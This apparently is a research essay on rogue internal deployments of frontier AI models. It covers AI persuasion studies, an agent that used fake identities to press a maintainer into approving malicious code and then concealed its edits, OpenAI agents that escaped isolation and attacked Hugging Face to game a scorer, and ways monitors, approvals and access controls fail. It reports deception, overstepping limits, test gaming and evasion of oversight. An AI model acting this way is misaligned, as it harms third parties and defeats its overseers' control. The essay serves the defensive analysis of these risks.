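In the first three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with a model about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international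 competition. Most of these groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement that they caused (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

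The coached debaters still lost after spending eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. They matched the models only when the researchers made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally a model replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

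The models seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers restricted them, and groups of persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

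In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than those who had the non-political chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by only 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

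### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

An employee has much more to lose than somebody in a survey. A participant who changes their mind about a policy loses nothing, and one who gives away part of a £1 bonus loses less than £1 and breaks no rule. An employee who starts an unauthorised run could lose their job, knows that they are talking to a model, and may have had training about this exact situation. An average movement of 13 points also doesn't mean that 13% of people would do something they had thought wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to decisions with higher stakes.

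Knowledge of the issue reduced the models' lead a little, from 7.0 points among participants who knew less to 5.4 among those who knew more. Staff at an AI developer know far more about AI than most people, so they may resist a claim that a model is suffering. But they will not have checked every technical claim it makes about a large program. A model that can produce dozens of plausible claims that people can't tell apart from false ones seems better suited to misleading a busy engineer than to converting her to a cause.

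A persuasive effect that fades would protect a company only against plans that need a helper for a long time. A person can start a run within minutes of agreeing to it, and the run will continue even if they change their mind a week later. A helper who has to keep a secret for months is less reliable, unless the model can keep talking to them.

In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an earlier experiment in which participants could earn a bonus for answering quiz questions correctly, while models or paid humans tried to steer them towards true or false answers. The models were more persuasive than the humans. Participants lost part of their pay if they believed a false answer, so they had a reason to resist, which makes this test somewhat more like the case of an employee whom a model deceives. But the stakes were still small, and giving a wrong answer in a quiz doesn't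 break any rules.

Long conversations with a chatbot can lead to much more serious acts. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left people confident of outlandish beliefs. The paper also simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with people, and concludes that even this user can come to hold such beliefs.

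These cases are extreme and very rare among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, so they don't show what a typical engineer would do. But they suggest that a 14-minute chat with a stranger is a poor guide to how much a model might influence someone who works with it every day for a year.

### The agent that pressed a software maintainer

In July 2026, during the AISI hacking tests described earlier, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a real person to approve malicious code for a public software project. No one had told it to deceive people. This was the most serious incident in the tests. The model could propose the code but not add it without approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project.

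According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and another person, who suspected it was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment.

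Researchers had already seen models use false identities when someone set them up to do so. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments, including the identities the accounts adopted to gain authority. In the AISI test, nobody had asked for fake identities. The agent was trying to solve a hacking challenge, and AISI thinks the deception arose from the agent's persistence.

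The agent sought an unwitting helper, so it presented the code as an ordinary contribution and did not try to convince anyone that an attack was a good idea. A model could use the same approach to get an employee to start an unmonitored run. This might be easier inside a company, because maintainers of public projects expect bad code from strangers, while employees have reason to trust a model that their own company built and that usually gives them good advice.

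The incident is weak evidence in other ways. Most of the harmful actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they don't show how often models behave like this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI's technical report, in a passage Simon Willison quotes on his blog, also acknowledges that it is unclear how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. And the agent failed, although AISI says that in several cases it came close to succeeding and that its failure depended on people being alert.

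### One helper is enough

A human manipulator can work on only a few colleagues at a time, while a model may talk to everyone in the company on the same day. Only one of them has to agree, so the outcome depends on the least cautious person, as with unapproved experiments. If 500 employees have enough access to launch the model and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

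The calculation leaves out the people who would report the model. Suppose it approaches the 500 one at a time, each has a 5% chance of reporting the conversation, and the first report ends the attempt. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it then falls to about 2%. If people reported only one approach in 1,000, the chance would be 32%. Engineers would soon be talking about a model that begged hundreds of them for its freedom. A model that suggested an unusual way of running a job might never prompt a report, so access to many people helps a model most when it needs an unwitting helper.

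A model could also approach everybody at once, before the company can react to a report. But separate conversations don't normally share a memory, so it couldn't easily learn from each refusal or coordinate its story. In the AISI tests, though, one agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

Colleagues offer protection even when nobody files a report. An engineer who mentions a model's odd suggestion to a colleague may learn why it is a bad idea. If a run needs two people's approval, the model has to persuade both, and the second may not have spent months getting to know it. A model's request to keep a conversation secret should therefore make an employee suspicious.

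The company may also have a record of the attempt before the run begins, because a model in the official system has to persuade people in conversations that the company can log and review. Pleas for freedom would be easy to find, but misleading technical advice is harder to spot because it looks like the other advice in the logs, some of which is honestly mistaken. The record may be missing, as it was for the Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody logged.

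There appears to be no confirmed case of an employee starting an unmonitored run of a frontier model because the model persuaded them to. This is somewhat reassuring about employees who help a model out of conviction, because people who act for a cause often want others to know about it, as Lemoine did. It is less reassuring about those who help unwittingly, because they would not know they had anything to confess, and the company might record the run as an engineer's mistake.

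## How a human launch differs from an AI that escapes by itself

A model can sometimes escape its safeguards without a person's help. An agent that has its own weights and some chips could start another copy of itself, and one confined to a closed test environment could break out. These AI-initiated escapes can end the same way as a launch by an employee, with a model running unmonitored on the developer's machines or somebody else's, but they start from different conditions.

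| | Launch by a person | Escape by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Often little, if the person's job includes starting runs | Often a lot, unless the agent already has the weights and chips |
| Access already held | The person's own accounts, which may cover weights, chips and monitoring | Whatever accounts and tools people gave the agent |
| Motive | Convenience, curiosity, money, a cause or power | Finishing a task, or a hidden goal |
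| Must the model be misaligned? | No | Yes, at least enough to overstep its limits |
| Possible offenders | Usually tens to thousands of people with different aims | Sometimes tens of thousands of copies with much the same tendencies |
| Deterrence | Loss of the job, prosecution | No job or liberty to lose, though a scheming model might fear retraining |
| Traces | Logins, messages and witnesses, but private planning | Written reasoning and commands, if somebody records them |
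| Shutdown | Simple on company machines, but the person may hide or restart the run | Simple on company machines once staff find it, very hard elsewhere |

### Skill, access and motive

A human launch takes less skill than an AI's escape, mostly because an engineer can often load the weights already, while a model usually has to get past some barrier first. Shlegeris's estimate of twenty lines of code applies to any person or model that already has this access.

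Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, gives an idea of how hard it would have been for an AI to escape by itself in April. Staff used the model widely as an autonomous agent but did not let it manage access controls. Anthropic thought that copying the weights to an outside server would take considerable planning and several highly suspicious actions, and that keeping an independent operation going there would be near or beyond the limits of the model's abilities. It was less confident that the model could not keep running unmonitored on Anthropic's own machines. It rated both its monitoring and the chance that somebody would notice the chip use as weak protection, and relied more on its finding that the model had no apparent goal of using such a run to do harm.

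People also tend to know more than AIs do about the monitoring they have to avoid, and an engineer who doesn't know can ask a colleague. Anthropic doesn't tell most of its agents which monitoring covers them, and says they generally guess badly.

The motives can be similar. Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview tried to copy itself out of the company's systems, it would most likely be as an extreme way around some obstacle to its task. It also found it somewhat plausible that the model might start an unmonitored internal run to get around a permission or usage limit. A hurried engineer might do this for the same reason. But a model that does this is misaligned in that it disregards a limit its developer set, while the engineer could be running a well-behaved model. A malicious engineer might prefer a well-behaved model because it follows instructions reliably.

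### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People and agents both contributed to the break-in, and unusually good records make it possible to tell their contributions apart. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which let them examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

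People chose the test and its conditions. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In its disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors did not cover the test either. Staff launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and gave some of them enough computing power to run for days.

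Neither model was helpful-only, according to Wijk and colleagues, although Transformer called them guardrail-free. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw.

Staff also missed warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, although neither was allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared service. OpenAI paused several tests, repaired the service and approved a restart on 7 July.

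Nobody told the agents to bypass OpenAI's restrictions or attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet, but they overcame both restrictions by exploiting software flaws, some previously unknown. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, often correctly, since by one estimate 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which an employee could have found out by looking at the code. The scorer made no such check, so the break-in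 could not have improved their scores.

The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined it. OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused, and one that hesitated until another agent posted an authorisation it had no power to give.

A conspiracy of 700 people would almost certainly have failed. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would be less than 1 in 1,000. Copies of one model are not independent in this way, so an argument that persuades one may persuade nearly all of them.

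The agents escaped from their isolation, but OpenAI's account describes no copying of weights. The agents kept running on OpenAI's own systems, in tests its staff had started. The tests were not rogue deployments at first, because the isolation was meant to make up for the missing classifiers. Once the agents broke out, neither safeguard was in place, and an approved test had become close to a rogue deployment without anyone launching a new one.

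People therefore launched the agents, the agents made the attempt, and both share responsibility for the failure to stop it. OpenAI later found that the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. It also estimates that its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate is for the monitors it had in August, after it had improved them with hindsight. Even so, the decision to run the test without these protections seems to have mattered at least as much as the model's tendencies. People had also shaped those tendencies, since OpenAI's training had accidentally rewarded some earlier cheating.

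### Insiders, outsiders and AI agents

After introducing the idea of rogue deployments, Shlegeris compared how companies protect themselves against their users and against their own engineers. Users are numerous but need little access, so software can enforce fixed limits on them. For example, nothing a user types into a Facebook post should show them a stranger's private messages. Engineers need much broader access, so companies have colleagues review their code and require several people to approve sensitive commands. Engineers are also fewer, and they can't keep testing the defences because a company that catches one can dismiss them or call the police.

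Shlegeris thinks AI agents working inside a developer combine the hard parts of guarding against employees and guarding against users. They will probably need an engineer's access to do an engineer's work, and like users, they may greatly outnumber the people guarding against them. He had the impression that security staff at AI companies were planning for an easier case, in which agents work through small, locked-down systems as outsiders do. He doubted that such systems would let the agents do their jobs, though he wasn't sure.

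There is a reasonable case for the security staff's plan. A company can make an agent ask permission every time, even a thousand times a day, though an engineer would resign under that rule. It can also divide a job between agents, so that one writes the code and another, with different permissions, deploys it. And it can keep the chips that run a model separate from the machines on which the model uses its tools. An agent with permission to work on those machines would then have no control over the chips, which would make it much harder for the agent to start an unmonitored internal run.

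But somebody has to design these divisions and judge thousands of requests. Locked-down systems can also fail. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, the agents had roughly an outsider's access, but they still got out because the system confining them had flaws and a very large number of agents were searching for those flaws.

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that the US government should treat models as insiders. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that models increasingly have the authorised access that makes somebody an insider. They run on the US military's classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil. In experiments, models have sabotaged work, blackmailed people, leaked information and tried to copy themselves. Apollo cautions that such experiments are often designed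 to provoke this behaviour and don't show how models will behave in ordinary use.

Most of the government's insider-risk rules apply to a "person" or to "personnel", so a misbehaving model may fall outside them. Apollo recommends testing models in the situations where they will be deployed, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both.

This gap seems worth closing, because an office that looks only for disloyal employees may never check what the agents on its network are doing. But Apollo goes too far when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. One difference is vetting, since investigators can check a person's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, but a new model has no comparable history. Testers can instead put the same model through thousands of staged temptations, which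 no employer could do to a person, although the model may recognise that it is being tested.

A company that dismisses one of 100 engineers for misconduct keeps 99 others, who have their own aims. But if one copy of a model misbehaves, the other copies would probably do much the same in its place, so the company may have to restrict all of them. OpenAI did this when it deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack.

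A developer can also change a model's behaviour or surroundings and then put it back to work. Transformer reports that another unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and published its test results, despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and returned it to internal use, whereas few companies would take back an engineer who had done what the model did.

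### Would defences against people also stop a scheming model?

In his original post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris suggested that guarding against rogue insiders and outside attackers "might mostly suffice for guarding against schemers". He offered this as a hot take and meant schemers of roughly human ability. The idea is useful because a company that doubts its model would scheme may still worry about spies.

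The strongest reason to think the same defenses can work against human insiders and escaping AIs is that both need a model's weights and some chips to run it. Requiring a second person to approve any release of the weights obstructs both a spy and a model that has taken over an engineer's account. A cap on outgoing data and a reliable record of what every chip is doing also help against both. OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face included tighter control over access to weights and better isolation of risky work, both of which would also hinder human intruders. Tests can serve both purposes too. METR's researcher, while playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, found gaps that a human insider could also have used.

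Models are much faster than people, however. An agent that takes 120 actions an hour is slow by the standards of current models, but 700 such agents would take 84,000 actions in that hour. A person taking one action a minute would take 60. Requiring approval before an action slows down both the agents and the person, but an alarm that is investigated the next morning may be adequate only against the person.

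Large numbers of copies can find rare weaknesses. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way through a barrier, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. If the agents can exchange messages, one success is enough for all of them. But every attempt also gives the developer a chance to notice. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, at least one alarm would be almost certain. Having many copies therefore helps the agents most when nobody is monitoring them, or when staff see the alarm and let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

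Defences against employees also rely on fear of punishment. Most people with access to valuable things never try to steal them, partly because they fear prison, so physical and technical barriers only have to stop the few who try. A model has no career or liberty to lose, but it may still have something at stake, since a developer can retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic considers it possible in principle that a misaligned model would do nothing for months to avoid getting caught. But that kind of caution requires long-term goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to avoid failing a test, and the prospect of punishment doesn't seem to have deterred them.

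A second approver protects a company only if the two approvers are unlikely to share the same bad intention. That is usually true of two engineers, but it may not be true when one copy of a model reviews the work of another.

Evidence from the companies is also unfavourable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Either the companies' defences against insiders were not enough to stop models, or the companies did not yet have good ones. The second seems at least partly true, and Shlegeris's suggestion is not reassuring until the companies have good defences.

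Controls on weights would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were already running and did not need a second copy. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. So Shlegeris's suggestion is fairly convincing for the danger he had in mind, in which a model no more skilled than a good engineer tries to launch itself from the weights. It is much less convincing for agents that break out of approved work, and it will apply to fewer models as their abilities grow.

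### Do defences against models restrain people?

A closed test environment limits what an agent can reach, but it does not restrict the person who set it up. Many monitors look for signs that a model is going beyond its instructions, so they may miss a model that is following harmful instructions from an employee.

A model's trained refusals restrain people who can't get a helpful-only version. Other kinds of good behaviour do little to stop someone with harmful aims. OpenAI is now training its agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions. That should help against agents of the kind that led the attack on Hugging Face, but instructions from a chief executive will usually look authorised.

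A safeguard is least able to restrain the people who administer it. Someone has to repair a monitor, update it and decide what it covers, and anyone who can do this can generally also weaken it. Such a safeguard can protect the company against the model and most of the staff, but protecting the company against the administrators requires other people with the power to check what they do.

Some of the measures taken after the 2026 incidents bind people as well as models. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It requires monitoring whenever its stronger Astra models use tools for any purpose. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. An engineer in a hurry will find these rules difficult to skip if software enforces them, but if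 they exist only on paper, they depend on the engineer's willingness to follow them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, still under construction, to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Accidents are probably the most common kind of human launch, so these controls are worth building. But a control that catches a mistaken setting may not stop someone who chose the setting on purpose, or the engineers who maintain the control.

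The main risk assessments also barely cover human launches. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview excludes intentional misuse, and METR counts a deployment as rogue only if it runs without human knowledge or permission. A run that an employee starts on purpose doesn't meet that definition, because the employee knows about it. A developer could therefore do well in both assessments and still not know how easily its staff could launch an unmonitored model.

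### When a person starts the run and a model extends it

Many real incidents don't fit neatly into either column of the comparison, because a person starts the run and the model takes it further. How much each contributes varies widely. At OpenAI, the agents broke through barriers that people had put there. In the three break-ins that Anthropic found when it reviewed its old tests, the set-up was more to blame. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment, which unintentionally left the model able to reach the internet. The model had been given a fictional scenario and told to break into another machine on the network by any method it liked, and it may have mistaken the real organisations it entered for part of the exercise.

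The unlogged agents on Anthropic's sensitive cluster are a third variation, since the employee started only the first of them.

What the person authorised and what the model added need different remedies. A better approval process might have prevented the launch on the cluster, or at least made the task less vague. It would have done little at OpenAI, where people approved the test and repeated their approval after an outage. Limits on the number of agents running at once, their running time and their access address what the model added, and they work even if nobody foresees what the model will try.

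Ending a mixed run may also solve less than it appears to. OpenAI's repairs in early July happened to erase the agents' messages, but by 8 July newly started agents had set up another way to communicate, without needing to remember the first. The tendency to look for such a channel was in the weights, so each new run of the same model under the same conditions was likely to produce it again. A company can remove a human offender and keep the system, but here OpenAI had to change the system, the model or both.

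The worst combination may be a careless person and a scheming model. Suppose the engineer who ran a model over the weekend to sort test results had used one that aimed to keep itself running. She would have given it access to the weights, chips and a run without logging, which are the things a model has the most trouble getting by itself. The model would have added speed and a harmful aim, both of which she lacked. Screening her for disloyalty would have found nothing, and defences designed to catch an escaping model would not have covered a run outside the official system.

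On Monday she might stop her job and believe the run was over. If the model had used her account to start a second copy, that copy would still be running under her name. A colleague who noticed it would probably ask her about it, and she might honestly reply that it was only her test results.

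## Controls that stop a launch before it happens

An unmonitored run can do serious damage within an hour, so preventing one is better than finding it the next day. Someone might start one through haste or error, to run an unapproved experiment, to cause harm, or at a model's suggestion. The table below gives a rough judgement of how well six controls would stop each kind of launch if the developer enforced them properly.

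| Control | Haste or mistake | Unapproved experiment | Deliberate misuse | Persuasion by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Access for one task at a time | Strong | Some | Little | Some |
| Safeguards applied by default | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Two-person rule | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Vetting and continuing review | Little | Little | Some | Little |
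| A quick approved route | Strong | Some | None | Some |

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for these controls comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report describes five levels of protection against increasingly capable thieves, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about insiders |
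|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for the groups of employees who need it, and a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Opportunistic hackers | Little, because insiders are outside its scope |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on access, a second approver, no permanent access, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | A more advanced insider-threat programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors |
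| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with physical access |

Level 3 is the first to address insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached Level 2. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, using machines that release very little data. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them. At least two people must approve a change to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect.

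RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to define data centre requirements for that level.

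RAND's levels address the theft of weights, so they apply only in part to unmonitored internal runs. A researcher who is one of the 100 may run code of her own choosing on the weights. That code could in principle run the model, and the limit on outgoing data would not stop her. The more relevant level 3 requirement is that a sufficiently capable model should have no separate means of access that avoids the monitoring. A developer that met most of the list but neglected this requirement could be well protected against thieves but not against its own engineers taking shortcuts around the monitoring.

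### Fewer people, for less time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people at a developer can start an unmonitored run, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of an unsafe launch in a given year. The chance of at least one unsafe launch that year is then about 39%. If the company limits this access to 100 people, the chance falls to about 10%, and with 20 people it falls to 2%.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because a company will first remove the people who use their access least. Suppose 100 heavy users, who start runs every day, each have a 0.3% chance of an unsafe launch, and the other 400 each have a 0.05% chance. The combined chance is still 39%, but removing the 400 leaves it at 26% rather than 10%, because most of the risk came from the heavy users.

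Shorter access lists also have drawbacks. RAND points out that many existing workflows need full access to the weights, including those that use popular software for debugging or for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Some of the people who lose access may be doing safety research. RAND's experts disagreed about cutting access more than about most other measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes giving most researchers a restricted way to use the weights, so that fewer of them need the file itself.

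A short list also protects only the copies it covers. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice RAND rules out from level 2 upwards. Old models are also easy to forget. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators roughly how many people can query their internal models, retrain them or access their weights, including retired models that are still highly capable. They also recommend a separate count of people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. Without these numbers, a company doesn't know how many people could start an unmonitored run.

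Access can also expire. If each of the 500 people needs the weights on 10 of 250 working days a year, and their access lapses in between, about 20 of them have it on an average day. This helps a great deal against accidents. An old script can't use permissions that expired last month to load a model, and an agent can't use an engineer's access while she is working on something else. Expiry also limits what an unmonitored run can reach.

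But expiring access doesn't make a deliberate launch 25 times less likely, because a malicious employee can wait for a task that needs the weights, or invent one. The control also fails if people describe their tasks so broadly that the permission covers everything, or if the software renews access automatically to spare people from asking again. RAND wants nobody to have persistent access at level 3, so somebody has to judge the renewals.

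### Safeguards that apply by default

A developer can let thousands of employees use a model while giving almost none of them a way to run it themselves. A central service holds the weights and automatically applies the safeguards to every request. RAND describes how even training could work this way. Researchers would send in data and corrections, and the service would do the calculations that involve the weights and return the results without letting the researchers read the weights.

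This is probably the best single defence against haste, because it removes the shortcut. It also stops an engineer whom a model has persuaded that the official system is faulty, because she can't run her job elsewhere without the weights. An ordinary malicious employee would have to break into the service or recruit one of its administrators. RAND recommends that companies enforce security rules through software wherever they can. It mentions the millions of emails that people have sent to Mali's .ml addresses instead of the US military's .mil addresses, a problem that training people to type more carefully would not have solved.

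Exceptions weaken a safeguard that is on by default. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists manual vetting of users exempt from its classifiers as one of the company's protections against biological and chemical weapons. This vetting was sensible, but it could not protect against exemptions the company didn't know it had made, such as the gap on its feedback platforms.

Staff can also modify a protected system until it offers little protection. According to the Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems. The sources were worried about outside attacks, but unreviewed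 changes by several teams could also accidentally stop monitoring from working. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Exceptions have also weakened security at nuclear sites. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a Russian institute Bunn visited, where staff had to walk through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, a neighbouring building released radiation while making medical isotopes, which set off the American detector. The institute therefore switched that detector off on Thursdays and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every employee knew this and could have planned a theft for a Thursday.

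RAND's level 3 includes a partial remedy. The company keeps a protected master copy of all the software that secures the weights and frequently compares it with what is running. A mismatch might reveal an intruder, but RAND notes that it is worth correcting even if it is only a mistake. The comparison can't detect errors in the master copy itself. If somebody wrote an exception into the approved settings, as may happen when an exemption outlives its purpose, the two versions will match.

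A central service is expensive to build and has to support every legitimate job, including work on a model that finished training yesterday. If it can't, people with deadlines will ask for a way around it, and managers will have good reasons to agree. When the service breaks, everyone's work stops, so the company also needs an emergency procedure that doesn't become routine.

### The two-person rule

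A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve an act before it can happen. In the example with 500 people, suppose the software won't start an unmonitored run without a second approval, and let *q* be the chance that the approver wrongly agrees to an unsafe one. The yearly chance of at least one unsafe launch becomes 1 − (1 − 0.001 × *q*)⁵⁰⁰, which depends almost entirely on how the approver behaves.

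| Second approver | *q* | Yearly chance of an unsafe launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 39% |
| Wrongly agrees 5% of the time | 5% | 2.5% |
| As above, but one unsafe launcher in ten has an accomplice who always agrees | 14.5% | 7% |
| As above without accomplices, but the launcher may ask up to ten approvers | 40% | 18% |
| Wrongly agrees 80% of the time | 80% | 33% |

An independent and careful approver makes an unsafe launch about 16 times less likely. One who agrees 80% of the time removes only about a sixth of the risk, and the company's records would show two signatures in either case. Even a diligent approver may agree that often because they defer to a senior colleague or depend on an executive for their next promotion.

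In the table's fourth case, somebody can take a refused request to another approver, so ten careful approvers protect the company much less than one would. The company can fix this by having software assign the approver, preferably from another team, and by showing each approver any earlier refusals.

A model can also undermine the second-approver rule by persuading people. An argument that has convinced one engineer is probably persuasive, so it is more likely than a random request to convince her colleague, especially if they do similar work and both trust the same model. In the worst case, the approver asks the model whether the run is safe, and the company in effect has no second approver. An approver should therefore get the reasons from a person who understands the job and check them against evidence that the model did not write.

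Managers of nuclear sites have tended to underestimate collusion. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which most nuclear security experts considered a single malicious insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet about 10% of the crimes in one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites involved insider conspiracies. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

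A two-person rule can also fail when both people are honest, if someone coerces them both. In 2004, opening the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers. Robbers took the families of two managers hostage, and the managers helped them remove £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of involvement in the robbery, but a court acquitted him.) Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI developers give employees a confidential way to report that someone is pressuring them. This would help more against slow blackmail than against a kidnapping.

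Approvers may let unsafe launches through more often from boredom than from blackmail. In the example, the 500 people attempt about one unsafe launch every two years. If they also make 50 legitimate requests between them each working day, only about one request in 25,000 is unsafe. An approver could agree to everything for years and never see a bad result. The company could measure *q*, rather than guess it, by occasionally sending approvers fake requests that they should refuse.

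Such tests can mislead if the people being tested are warned. At Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, the security contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in simulated attacks. Investigators found in 2004 that its managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. An AI developer that rewards teams for catching fake requests would have to hide the timing of those requests from managers who are judged on the results.

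The rule also slows work, especially at night and at weekends, when a second person is harder to reach, so a company can't sensibly apply it to every use of a model. It fits best where an act is rare and hard to undo, such as copying the weights or starting a run with the normal safeguards off. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each complete copy of the weights. The rule also needs technical enforcement, because a thief or someone in a hurry could ignore a written policy. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the second approval of sensitive code, whether through a software override or by editing the files directly.

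### Vetting and continuing review

Background checks are meant to find people who mean harm, and they do little to identify people who will take a shortcut or trust a misleading model. Their value is limited even against malicious insiders. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, passed lie detector tests. Bunn and Sagan point out that many thieves at other guarded sites showed no sign of dishonesty until long after they joined.

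Screening is harder because such people are rare. Suppose that 5 of a developer's 5,000 employees would misuse a model if they could. A check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would catch four, miss one, and flag about 100 innocent people. Those 100 might include some of the company's best researchers, and the check could easily flag people with family abroad more often than others. If the company then treats innocent employees badly, it may give them the kind of grievances it was trying to detect.

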